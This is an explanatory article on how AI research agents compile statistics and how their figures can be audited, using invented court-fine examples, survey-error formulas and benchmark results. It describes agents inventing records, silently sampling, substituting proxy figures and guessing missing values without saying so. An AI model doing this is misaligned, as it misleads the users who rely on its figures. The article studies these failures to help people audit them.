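# How reliable are AI research agents when they compile statistics, and how can their figures be audited?

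## How a research agent compiles a statistic

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources and writes a cited answer with little human direction. Companies mostly sell these systems as "deep research". OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), an introduction for users, says the version in ChatGPT scans many sources, produces a structured report with citations, and is useful to consulting, finance and legal teams.

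People in those jobs need data, such as how many medical devices a regulator recalled or which firms in a sector met a revenue target. Sometimes the data is already on a web page and the agent only has to find it. Often the agent has to compile it from dozens or hundreds of pages. How far anyone can trust the result depends on how the agent compiled it, and the final report leaves out much of that process.

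At the end of 2026, the big American AI companies all offer a research agent. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT first proposes a research plan that the user can edit, then searches the web, uploaded files and connected apps, and returns a report with a list of sources. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes two versions for developers, a quick one and a more exhaustive "Max". Anthropic includes its Research feature in paid Claude plans, according to *Use research on Claude*. Perplexity and Elicit sell similar tools. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for research, finds that such systems increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

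*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models a simplified agent with three actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short excerpts, and a fetch returns the text of one page. A language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, takes in everything gathered so far and picks the next action, so the agent itself decides how much reading a question needs. When it picks "stop", it writes the answer from what it has. Google estimates that a typical task takes about 80 searches and a very thorough one up to 160, with a limit of 60 minutes.

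### From a question to a figure

A journalist or a law student might ask a research agent, "How many court decisions in 2025 dealt with citations invented by AI, and what was the average fine?" Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents written with a chatbot that cite nonexistent judgments, and some judges have fined them for it.

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between finding a number that already exists online, deriving one from several published values, and compiling a dataset row by row. To answer the court question from scratch, an agent must first compile a dataset of decisions, then derive a count and an average from it.

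The agent starts by defining the target quantity, the exact figure the user wants, with its population, period, place and unit. The question leaves most of that open. It names no country, and it does not specify whether a real judgment with an invented quotation counts, or whether the judge must have established that AI was the cause rather than only suspected it. Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes cases that would count under some of these definitions but not others. For one Texas case of 30 October 2025, Charlotin marks the use of AI as "Implied" and gives the outcome as a warning. In a Georgia bankruptcy case of the same day, the court could not locate a case that the debtor had cited and remarked that it might be an AI "hallucination", and the database lists no sanction.

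To calculate an average fine, a research agent must decide whether to count decisions that imposed no fine and, if so, whether to enter them as zeros. Suppose there are ten decisions, four of them with fines, of $1,000, $2,000, $5,000 and $12,000. The mean is $5,000 over the four fines and $2,000 over all ten decisions, with the other six counted as zeros. The median of the four fines is $3,500. Someone could defend any of these figures as "the average fine".

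Some systems try to clarify a question before they research it. ChatGPT may ask the user clarifying questions, and *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that looks for ambiguities in a question and resolves them before retrieving anything. Users can also leave these choices to the system. When Bosse and colleagues tested OpenAI's product in 2025, they answered its questions with "You decide", as many busy people probably do. Someone who later reads only the final figure may not know that any choices were made.

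Next the agent has to find the population, here every decision that fits the definition. Zhu and colleagues contrast such "find all" questions with ordinary "find one" questions, and write the answer as a set. If *T* is the type of thing the user wants and φ₁ to φₘ are the conditions, then for a question *q* and a collection of documents *C*:

Ans(*q*, *C*) = { every *e* mentioned in *C* such that type(*e*) = *T* and φ₁(*e*), …, φₘ(*e*) are all true }

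For the court question, *T* is "court decision", and the conditions include that the decision dates from 2025 and deals with citations invented by AI. The count is the size of the set. But search tools return only the top few results by relevance. If forty decisions fit and the tool returns ten, the other thirty never reach the model. Zhu and colleagues identify this fixed cut-off as a cause of systematic undercounting.

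Their experiments use a closed collection of documents, but the open web has no fixed limit, so an agent searching it must also judge when to stop. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "It does not exist". If several hundred decisions meet the criteria and each needs its own search, a run of 80 or even 160 searches, the figures Google gives, cannot cover them.

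An agent can get around this by starting from an existing list, such as Charlotin's database, but then its figure is subject to the list's limits. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces the database's scope note, which describes the database as a work in progress. The database covers only legal decisions, so it leaves out fake citations that no court addressed, and it includes some invented arguments that aren't citations. A reader who sees only a total can't tell which method the agent used or why it stopped where it did.

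Each decision then becomes a record, one row of the dataset, and the agent fills in the columns. Charlotin's complete row for *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, lists a federal court in New York, 22 June 2023, a lawyer, ChatGPT, ten fabricated cases among other faults, and a fine of 5,000 US dollars. The date would keep it out of the 2025 count. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats finding the full set of entities and filling in their attributes as separate challenges, and an agent can succeed at one but fail at the other.

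The fine might appear only in a separate order, or only in a news story. The agent can then leave the cell blank, use the second-hand value or guess. Gupta and colleagues report a case in which Google's agent was asked which EU country moved the least freight in 2022, among those with no Mediterranean coast and all five modes of freight transport. The agent identified the right candidates but couldn't find specific tonnages, so it approximated them and ranked the countries wrongly. Google advises users to instruct the agent to mark missing figures as unavailable instead of estimating them. Without such a label, a guessed fine is averaged with fines from real court orders, and readers can't tell which one was guessed.

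The same decision can also appear under a short case name on a blog, under a docket number in a legal database, and without a name in a newspaper. To remove duplicates, the agent has to choose a rule for deciding which entries match. A loose rule merges two separate rulings against the same lawyer, while a strict one counts a single ruling twice. Gupta and colleagues describe lists inflated by this double counting as a common failure. The agent also has to choose whether to count decisions or cases, since a first ruling and an appeal ruling in one lawsuit are two decisions but one case. Readers can't tell from the total how the agent made either choice.

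To calculate the statistic, the agent counts the rows, adds the fines and divides, but it also has to choose an exchange rate for a Canadian fine and decide whether an order to pay the other side's legal costs is a "fine". Errors in single records carry through to the result, and some change it much more than others.

Finally, the agent writes a sentence with the count and the average and attaches citations. Those citations can't show which rows the figures came from or which candidates the agent rejected. Some of this information is in the trace, the log of the agent's searches, page reads, code and intermediate notes. OpenAI includes an activity history in the report view, while Google's developer version omits the intermediate reasoning unless the developer turns it on. Even a full trace may not be enough. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable*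 that such logs record the queries, documents and code, but not which piece of evidence supports which claim.

### Fabricated records, silent sampling and proxy substitution

Some of these hidden decisions are matters of taste, but others make the figure wrong or misleading. The text below names three kinds of error and illustrates them with invented court examples.

A **fabricated record** is a row or value that has no source but that the agent presents as something it found. For example, the agent's table might include "*Harlow v. Denton Freight*, March 2025, fine $4,000" when no court ever decided such a case. A made-up fine in the row of a real decision also counts. Yu and colleagues describe how this can happen when the evidence is incomplete and the agent fills the gap with what the model learned in training.

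**Silent sampling** means examining only part of the population and reporting the result as if it covered the whole. The agent reads the sixty decisions that its first searches returned and reports their mean, $3,000, as the average fine in 2025. Sampling is a standard statistical method, but these sixty are probably the cases that made the news, which may well be the ones with large fines, and the reader doesn't know that there was a sample. Yu and colleagues find that agents often stop too early in tasks that call for counting or exhaustive retrieval.

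**Proxy substitution** means reporting an easier quantity in place of the target one without saying so. For example, the agent can't separate the 2025 decisions from the rest, so it gives a database's running total for all years as the count for 2025. The total is genuine and the link works, but it measures something other than the 2025 count. Bosse and colleagues saw a crude version in an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, which needed to compute a sum but found one of the terms and reported that as the answer.

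### Precision, recall and F1

To score a compiled list, testers compare it with an answer key, a reference answer that somebody prepared in advance. Precision is the share of the listed records that are genuine and belong in the list. Recall is the share of all the records that belong in the list which the agent found. If *S* is the agent's set and *G* the correct one, Gupta and colleagues define them like this, where the bars count members and ∩ marks the overlap:

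precision = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S*|

recall = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. Suppose 200 decisions belong in the list, and the agent returns 100, of which 90 are right. Precision is 0.90, recall is 0.45, and F1 is 0.60, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.675. If an agent listed every court decision it came across, its recall would approach 1, but its precision and F1 would fall towards zero. Wong and colleagues calculate F1 for both whole rows and single cells, because a row can contain a real decision but the wrong fine.

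Recall is harder to measure than precision, which anyone can estimate by checking rows from the agent's list. Measuring recall requires the full correct list, which is what the user wants the agent to produce. *Table-as-Search* (2026) states that building an exhaustive list is computationally infeasible for some of its own test tasks. Recall also seems to be the weaker of the two: in their 2025 tests, Wong and colleagues found it significantly lower than precision in every subset.

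### Existence checks and support checks

A reader without an answer key can still check whether each cited source exists (an existence check) and whether it contains what the agent attributes to it (a support check). *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes failures of existence from failures of "faithfulness".

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, has an example of each. One AI report said a British competition inquiry into Amazon ended in February 2024 and cited the government's page on the case. The page exists but gives the closing date as 3 November, so the citation passes the existence check but fails the support check. Another report put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion, which other sources confirm, but the link it cited did not work. The testers searched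 the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed.

Courts have arrived at the same two checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The second check matters because, as *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns, working links to pages on the right topic can create a false sense of trust.

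Both checks start from a citation, so neither can detect a decision that the agent missed. A list of sixty real decisions, each with the correct fine, would pass both checks on every row even if it omitted other decisions and so gave the wrong total for 2025.

### Why a compiled figure is harder to check

A reader can check the fine in *Mata v. Avianca* by opening the ruling and looking for $5,000. An average that the agent compiled itself doesn't appear in any source, so the reader needs the agent's definition, its list, the value in every row and the arithmetic, and then has to search for anything the list lacks. Rasheed and colleagues argue that as reports become easier to generate, this tracing becomes the main burden.

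Compiling a table by hand takes much more effort than having an agent do it. Google estimates that a typical run of its standard agent costs $1 to $3 and expects most tasks to finish within 20 minutes. The people who filled in tables by hand for Wong and colleagues needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per table, and a reader rebuilding an agent's table from scratch would face a similar amount of work.

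Comparing the figure with someone else's published total is quicker but can be inconclusive. Two correct totals can differ because one includes warnings and the other only fines. Totals can also agree because both came from the same incomplete database.

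## How errors in single records change the final figure

The effect of a wrong record on a compiled figure depends on the statistic and on the other errors in the table. Suppose courts issued 500 decisions in 2025 that fit the user's definition, and a research agent returns a table of 400 rows.

| Rows in the agent's table (invented) | Number |
|---|---|
| Genuine decisions, each counted once | 360 |
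| Fabricated decisions | 20 |
| Duplicates of decisions already listed | 12 |
| Real decisions outside the definition | 8 |
| **Total** | **400** |

Precision is 360/400, or 90%, if a duplicate counts as a false row. Recall is 360/500, or 72%, though a real auditor would have to estimate the total number of records that should have been found, here 500. F1 is 0.80.

Survey statisticians face the same problem with lists of people or addresses. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* groups missing units, out-of-scope units and duplicates under that term. Much of the arithmetic below comes from survey research.

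### Counts and cancelling errors

The agent reports 400 decisions, which is 20% too low, although it missed 140 of them, or 28%. The 40 false rows make up for some of the missing ones. Dividing recall by precision cancels out the number of genuine rows and gives

reported count / true count = recall / precision

Here the ratio is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. The count is correct whenever precision equals recall, however low both are. If there were 500 genuine decisions, an agent that listed 300 of them and 200 false ones would report the correct total with a precision and recall of only 60%.

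Fixing one kind of error can therefore make the count less accurate, even though it improves the list. If a user checks every row and deletes the 40 false ones, the count drops to 360, which is 28% too low.

Errors in single records can also offset each other in official counts. The Census Bureau (2022) compared the 2020 US census with a separate survey and estimated a net error of −0.24%, or about 782,000 people, which was not statistically different from zero. It also estimated that there were 18.8 million omissions and that 2.2% of the count was erroneous, mostly duplicates. Some of the omitted people may still be in the total, because the Bureau filled in records for people it knew little about. The errors did not cancel within some groups, as the census undercounted Hispanic people by 4.99% and overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.64%. In Puerto Rico, the Bureau estimated that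 9.1% of the records were duplicates and that the total was 5.7% too high. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) points out that a census with a nearly correct total could be less equitable than one that missed 1–2% of people everywhere.

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had small open models label 500 tweets as hate speech or not. In the answer key, 43.0% were hate speech, and one model, Zephyr, also labelled 43.0% as hate speech. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors, about 68 tweets in each direction, cancelled out, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the model was excellent.

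False rows can also outnumber missing ones, especially when an agent screens a large pool for something rare. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) splits a machine-made count into true items found and false positives, and the false positives grow with the number of items that don't qualify. Suppose an agent screens 100,000 decisions, of which 100 qualify. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the rest, it lists 90 qualifying decisions and about 100 others, so its count is about 90% too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses the same rates to show how sensitive counts of rare items are to false positives.

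### Averages and partial coverage

Suppose every one of the 500 decisions imposed a fine. The 360 that the agent found have a mean fine of $5,000, and the 140 that it missed have a mean of $2,000. The true mean is 0.72 × $5,000 + 0.28 × $2,000 = $4,160, so the mean of the found decisions is $840 too high. In general,

true mean = recall × (mean of found) + (1 − recall) × (mean of missed)

and subtracting this from the mean of the found records gives the coverage bias:

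bias = (1 − recall) × (mean of found − mean of missed)

For the court data, that is 0.28 × $3,000 = $840. Mohadjer and Choudhry, in *Adjusting for Missing Data in Low-Income Surveys*, give the same formula for people who don't answer a survey. In one of their hypothetical examples, mean monthly income is $1,500 for the 600 families who answered and $1,100 for the 220 who didn't, so the survey estimate is $107 too high.

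When an agent misses records, the error in its average depends on the share it missed and on how much those records differ from the ones it found. An agent calculating the average fine could miss half the decisions and still get the average right, if the missed fines had the same mean as the ones it found. If it missed only 5% of the decisions, but those had a mean fine of $50,000, its average of $5,000 would be $2,250 too low.

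The $840 covers genuine rows only. If the 40 false rows also average $5,000, the reported average stays at $5,000. If they average $1,000, the reported average falls to $4,600, which is only $440 too high, so deleting the false rows would again move the figure away from the truth. The average can also be wrong when the count is correct. *Total Survey Error framework*, a teaching text, gives the example of an outdated list of ten employees. Two have left the firm and two new colleagues are missing, so the list has the right length, but its mean pay is 1,515 instead of 1,475.

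Errors in two statistics can also partly cancel when the statistics are multiplied. If the false rows average $5,000, the agent's table gives total fines of 400 × $5,000 = $2.0 million, while the true total is 500 × $4,160 = $2.08 million. The total is only 4% too low because the count is 20% too low and the average is 20% too high.

Blank cells cause the same kind of bias. When an agent can't find an order and leaves the fine blank rather than guessing, it computes the average from the remaining rows. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of AI systems that classify people by name, warns that skipping uncertain cases biases an estimate if the skipping is related to the outcome. If nobody writes about small fines, the blanks will be mostly small fines and the average will be too high.

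Wrong values affect the final figure differently from missing ones. If the agent randomly reads some fines too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel in a long table, but they don't if it treats every Canadian fine as US dollars. A single error can also matter. Entering $50,000 for a $5,000 fine raises the mean of 400 rows by $112.50 but barely moves the median.

### Why a larger sample does not cure the bias

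How much it helps to let the agent read more decisions depends on which ones it reads next. Search engines tend to favour items that are already popular or highly ranked, as *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that retrieval systems have trouble with rarely mentioned entities, so adding search to a language model doesn't by itself ensure that it will find them.

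Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, ran about 37,000 commercial queries through OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search and checked which of 533 brands appeared. In one setup, category leaders such as Salesforce appeared in 77% of the relevant queries and regional companies in 3%. About half of the specialist and regional brands did not appear in any run. The queries asked for recommendations, and an agent told to list everything might search more thoroughly. But repeating the same kind of search thousands of times did not find the missing brands.

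The mean of a random sample also differs from the true mean, but by chance and in either direction. The typical error is roughly σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the fines and *n* is the number of decisions drawn. If σ is $4,000, the typical error is about $800 for 25 decisions and $400 for 100. So the mean of 25 randomly drawn decisions would typically be a little closer to the true mean than the mean of the agent's 360 prominent ones.

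A confidence interval would also make the agent's estimate look more accurate than it is. Treating the 360 fines as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about $4,590 to $5,410, but the true mean is $4,160, well below that range. Collecting more rows from the same searches would narrow the interval but might not move it closer to the true mean.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, documented this with real surveys. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. Bradley and colleagues use an exact decomposition of the error:

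error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

*N* is the size of the population, and ρ is the correlation between a record's value and whether it gets into the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. In the court example, ρ is about 0.34, the square root is 0.62 and σ is $4,000, which again gives an error of $840. When the list is complete, the square root is zero and the error disappears, but until then a moderate ρ can produce a large error. In the largest populations, even a tiny ρ can do so. Meng calculated in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* that about 2.3 million self-reported voting preferences were as informative as a random sample of about 400.

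### How small error rates multiply

An agent can get most cells in a table right and still almost never produce a table without errors. Suppose each cell has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, so that an error in one cell doesn't change the chance of an error in another. A row of five cells then has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being entirely right. A table of twenty such rows has 100 cells, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰).

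The rule also applies to a figure that the agent derives from several others. If it needs *k* looked-up numbers and finds each with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. With three numbers and a 10% failure rate for each, it succeeds in 0.9³, or 73%, of attempts and fails in 27%. Bosse and colleagues instead describe a failure rate "raised to the power of the number of terms", which can't be right as written, because adding terms would then make failure less likely, and a 10% failure rate would shrink to 0.1% with three terms. Their practical advice, to find a formula that needs fewer terms, still holds.

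Independence is a strong assumption. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested it in *APIFlow-Bench* by giving agents chains of up to 20 linked tasks on simulated web services. GPT-5.5 solved single tasks 94.9% of the time on average. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference arose because the grading of chains skipped some intermediate checks. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, because a model that handles the early tasks in a simulated environment tends to handle the later ones too.

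Models can also notice and correct their mistakes, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) observes. But one mistake can also cause others. For example, an agent that adopts the wrong definition at the start can get every later row wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the multiplied probability as only a baseline and cites evidence that agents often fail to recover from a first mistake.

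Dependence between errors changes where they occur in a table. If a table has 20 rows of five cells and five cells are wrong, 95% of the cells are correct wherever the errors are. If all five errors are in the same row because the agent misread one court's website, 19 of the 20 rows are correct. If they are in five different rows, only 15 rows are correct.

An error in the table doesn't always change the final figure. A wrong docket number, for example, doesn't affect the average fine. But a ratio such as "fines per lawyer" will be wrong if either of its two inputs is badly wrong, unless the errors happen to offset each other.

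### A proxy as an unknown ratio

Proxy substitution, where an agent reports a different quantity from the one it was asked for, can make a figure wrong even when every record is correct. Suppose a database lists 900 decisions from all years, 500 of them from 2025, and the agent reports 900 as the count for 2025. The reported figure is 1.8 times the correct one, but a reader who sees only the 900 doesn't know that ratio.

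Better data collection doesn't change *c*. If the agent had found only 72% of the 900, it would have reported 648, and a more thorough search would have moved the answer towards 900 and away from 500. To correct the figure, somebody has to find the ratio, for instance by sorting the entries by year, which amounts to measuring the target quantity.

Halterman and Keith (2025) note in *What is a protest anyway?* that four established datasets define "protest" differently. One requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes, while another has no minimum size and includes violence by protesters. They simulated a study of how peaceful protests affect an outcome, using 10,000 machine labels and 1,000 expert labels to correct them. The correction removed the bias when the definition was complete, but not when the definition left open whether violent events counted. In that case the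 estimate stayed biased however accurate the machine labels were, because the experts were applying the wrong definition too.

### Counts, averages, shares and trends compared

The same fault can ruin one statistic and leave another intact.

| Fault | Count | Average | Share | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Too low | Biased if missed values differ from found ones | Biased if the agent misses one group more often | Biased if coverage changes over time |
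| Fabricated, duplicate or out-of-scope rows | Too high | Moves towards the mean of the false rows | Moves towards the mix in the false rows | Biased if their proportion changes |
| Wrong values | Unaffected, unless they decide what qualifies | Random errors largely cancel, shared ones don't | Biased if misclassifications don't balance | Biased if wrong dates move records between periods |
| Proxy | Off by an unknown ratio | Off by an unknown ratio | Off by an unknown ratio | Growth rate right only if the ratio is stable |

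A share is an average of zeros and ones, so the coverage formula applies to it directly. Suppose lawyers filed the invented citations in 200 of the 500 decisions and people representing themselves filed them in the other 300, so the true share of lawyers is 40%. If the agent finds 180 of the 200 and 180 of the 300, it again has 360 genuine decisions, but the share of lawyers among them is 50%. If it had found 72% of each group, the share would have been right despite the 140 missing decisions.

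Similarly, a trend can be correct despite poor coverage if coverage is the same each year. Suppose the true count doubled from 250 in 2024 to 500 in 2025. An agent that finds 80% of the true count in both years reports 200 and 400, which correctly shows the doubling. If older decisions are harder to find and the agent reports only 150 for 2024 but still 400 for 2025, it shows growth of 167% instead of 100%.

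Researchers disagree about how far to trust such comparisons. In the Facebook survey, the error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in mid-May, so the survey exaggerated both the vaccination rate and its rise. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, reply that the survey performed well for its intended goals and that the framework of Bradley and colleagues applies only to estimates of a population's level. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) likewise concludes that these surveys, used appropriately, can reveal relative patterns. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed poorly with official data in March 2021 (a rank correlation of 0.31) but much better in May (0.78). A bias drops out of a comparison only if it stays roughly constant, and readers can't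 tell whether it did from the totals in an agent's report.

A proxy can also give the right growth rate if its ratio to the target stays constant. A database's running total doesn't meet this condition because it rises whenever someone adds a case, even in a year when the number of new decisions fell.

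## Tests with known answers

The formulas in the previous section take precision, recall and cell accuracy as inputs. Researchers measure these with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an answer key. In the best results from 2026, AI systems got about four in five table cells right but completed only about one table in five without an error.

### How testers build an answer key

Wong and colleagues built WideSearch from real users' questions, which annotators rewrote to remove ambiguity. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue, and its answer key has 533 rows. An annotator compiled the key for each task by searching the web. The team then discarded any task that a language model could complete from memory, and any that took the annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages. Experts graded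 a commercial agent's answers to the remaining tasks, and the team revised a task and its key if the experts' grades agreed with the scoring program's less than 95% of the time. The final set has 100 tasks in English and 100 in Chinese. The tables average about 940 cells in English and about 2,000 in Chinese.

Answer keys like these take a lot of work to make by hand. For *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) instead had an AI agent build 228 Korean tables on subjects such as TV seasons, dynasties, sports leagues and elections. Each table went through three checks. A model without web access had to be unable to reproduce the table from memory, a second agent had to arrive at almost the same list of members from the question alone, and a separate pass looked up every value again and dropped any column where the two lookups disagreed. A native speaker reviewed only a sample. These checks catch many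 errors, but two agents that rely on the same incomplete web page will agree on the same wrong answer.

DeepSearchQA, by Gupta and colleagues, is a set of 900 prompts in 17 fields. Some prompts have a single answer and others ask for a list, such as all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles vaccination rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Three human reviewers researched the answers without seeing the key, and the team then resolved any disagreements and removed ambiguous prompts.

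Bosse and colleagues took about 40% of the 89 tasks in Deep Research Bench from work for their company's clients. Another quarter came from published analyses, which they blocked so that agents couldn't copy the answer, and they invented the rest. The agents search a stored copy of the web, typically 15,000 pages for a task whose answer is one number, so that models released months apart use the same pages.

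AGGBench, by Zhu and colleagues, tests counting with 362 questions about 45 research papers, such as "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?" A language model marked which passages contained evidence for each question, and people checked its labels and corrected about 10%. Zhu and colleagues then mixed in unrelated documents until only about 1% of the passages were relevant.

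### Most cells right, few tables complete

A program grades a WideSearch table by matching its rows to those in the answer key and comparing the cells. A language model judges whether, for example, two spellings name the same venue. The table counts as a success only if every row and cell is right and nothing extra is included.

In August 2025 the best system, a team of agents running on OpenAI's o3 model, completed 5.1% of the tables. Ten people working alone completed 20%. Wong and colleagues gave each of them two tasks and unlimited time, and let them use any tools they liked, including AI assistants.

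OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, has since run the benchmark with newer ones. In *WideSearch search results on OpenRouter* (2026), the best combination was GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search engine and up to 25 rounds of searching. It scored 84.0% on cells and completed 21 of 100 tables, at an average of 83 cents and 2.3 minutes per table. The people who worked alone in 2025 did about as well, although they attempted only 20 tables between them.

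One of OpenRouter's examples shows how the cell score works. The task was to list the abortion clinics operating within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, in 2024, with county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The answer key has six clinics and 30 cells. An agent that could search only once found three clinics and got the Saturday hours of one of them wrong, so 14 of its 15 cells were right. Precision is 14/15, recall is 14/30, and F1 is 62.2%. A clinic count based on the agent's list would be three instead of six.

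Results on Korean tables were similar. GPT-5.5, the model with the highest row score in Jeong's test, Ko-WideSearch, completed 19.3% of them. Both benchmarks report an "Item-F1", but they calculate it differently. In WideSearch it scores every cell, while in Ko-WideSearch it scores only whether the agent found the right members of the list, not whether the rest of their rows is correct. GPT-5.5's Item-F1 of 92.8 on Ko-WideSearch therefore doesn't mean that it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 84.0 on WideSearch.

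| Benchmark and system | List members | Cells | Whole rows | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch, 2025: team of o3 agents | – | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| WideSearch, 2025: people working alone | – | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20% |
| WideSearch, 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 84.0% | – | 21.0% |
| Ko-WideSearch, 2026: GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 74.3% (only in rows that match the key) | 53.7% | 19.3% |

The drop from 92.8 to 53.7 means GPT-5.5 usually listed the right rows but often got something in them wrong. Jeong sorted the tables from another strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, by the first thing that went wrong. The model failed to produce the right list in 18% of tables, produced a good list but got at least one cell wrong in 66%, and got everything right in 16%. In a closer look at three models, only 55% of the cells that called for a number were right.

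In the 2025 WideSearch tests, by contrast, missing records were the main problem, and recall was well below precision. Jeong found the two almost equal for list members, at 86% and 85% for GPT-5.5 in the closer look. The tasks probably explain the difference. A football league has a fixed number of teams in a season, and some website lists them all. Nobody has a complete official list of court decisions about invented citations, so when a researcher asks an agent to count them, missing rows are at least as big a concern as wrong cells.

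More searching seems to help a given model. OpenRouter kept the model and search engine the same and changed only the limit on searching. With one round, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8% on cells and got 13% of the tables entirely right. With up to 25 rounds, it reached 84.0% and 21%, which still left 79 of 100 tables with an error. Jeong concludes that more searching doesn't help, because one of the weakest models, Qwen3.6, made 66 tool calls per table and GPT-5.5 made only 33. But that compares different models, and a weak model may search a lot because it isn't finding what it needs.

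### Errors cluster in some tables

If errors were independent, agents that got 84% of cells right would almost never get a whole table right. They would get the 30-cell clinic table fully right only 0.5% of the time (0.84³⁰), and a 100-cell table about three times in 100 million. Only two of the 200 WideSearch tables have fewer than 100 cells. To get 21% of its tables fully right with independent errors, an agent would need to get 98.5% of cells right if every table had 100 cells, and 99.8% if every table had 940.

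GPT-5.6 Sol completed 21% of the tables without error and had a cell score of 84%, so its errors must be concentrated in some of the tables. If the cell score is an average over tables, as in Wong and colleagues' original scoring, the other tables averaged about 80%.

The clustering is even clearer in the results for Claude Opus 5, which used the same search engine and search limit. It scored only 68.2% on cells but still completed 20.2% of its tables, so its imperfect tables must have averaged about 60%. With about 100 tables per model, the share of complete tables is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, which is far too little to make the results consistent with independent errors.

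Errors can cluster in several ways. When an agent misses a row, it loses every cell in that row. In the clinic example, the agent missed or got wrong 16 of the 30 cells, and 15 of those were in the three rows it never found. An agent that misunderstands a column can get every cell in it wrong. The scoring program gives zero to a table it can't read, even if the contents are correct. Some tables are also easier than others because one web page has the whole list.

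Errors seem to cluster within rows too. Jeong's easy tables have a median of three columns, one of which identifies the row, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% on whole rows. If errors in the other two cells were independent, each cell would be right about 77% of the time. The hard tables have a median of seven columns, two of which identify the row, so the same accuracy would give a row score of about 27% (0.77⁵). GPT-5.5 actually scored 48.1%. The comparison is rough because most of the hard tables cover sports seasons, which tend to be well documented.

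The benchmark's 84% average is therefore a poor guide to any single table from an agent, which may be perfect or missing half its rows. Checking a few of the table's cells is more informative, and if one is wrong, the rest are more likely to be wrong than the average suggests.

### Stopping early and padding the list

An agent that isn't sure whether its list is complete can stop too soon or add doubtful items to be safe. Gupta and colleagues sorted every answer into one of four groups to distinguish these errors.

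| Answer to a DeepSearchQA prompt | Gemini Deep Research | GPT-5 Pro | o3 Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right set | 66.1% | 65.2% | 44.2% |
| All the right items, plus wrong ones | 10.3% | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| Some right items missing | 13.7% | 12.6% | 23.9% |
| Nothing right | 10.0% | 14.1% | 20.1% |

The third row is 100% minus the sum of the other three. Both kinds of error are common, but missing items are more common for all three systems.

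The scoring method affects whether an agent should risk missing items or including wrong ones. Scoring only recall rewards padding, so Bosse and colleagues usually cap the number of items an agent may return on tasks scored this way, but a user who says only "find all of them" sets no such limit.

The Gemini agent averaged an F1 of 81.9%, about 16 points above its share of exactly right answers. By the same calculation as before, its imperfect answers averaged only 47% because many of them contained nothing right, so the 81.9% average doesn't mean that every answer was nearly right.

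Gupta and colleagues also let the Gemini agent try each prompt eight times, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 67.2% to 85.7%, so the agent can often find the right answer on another attempt. Extra attempts help a user only if there is a way to identify the correct one without the answer key.

Some failures had more to do with tools than with search. One prompt asked for airports whose punctuality ranking had improved between 2023 and 2024. GPT-5 Pro found the official spreadsheet that supposedly had all the data, reported that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped. The Gemini agent had the same problem, but it looked for other sources and got part of the answer. Statistical agencies publish a lot of their data in spreadsheets, so this is a serious weakness in an agent used to compile figures.

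### Single numbers and official statistics

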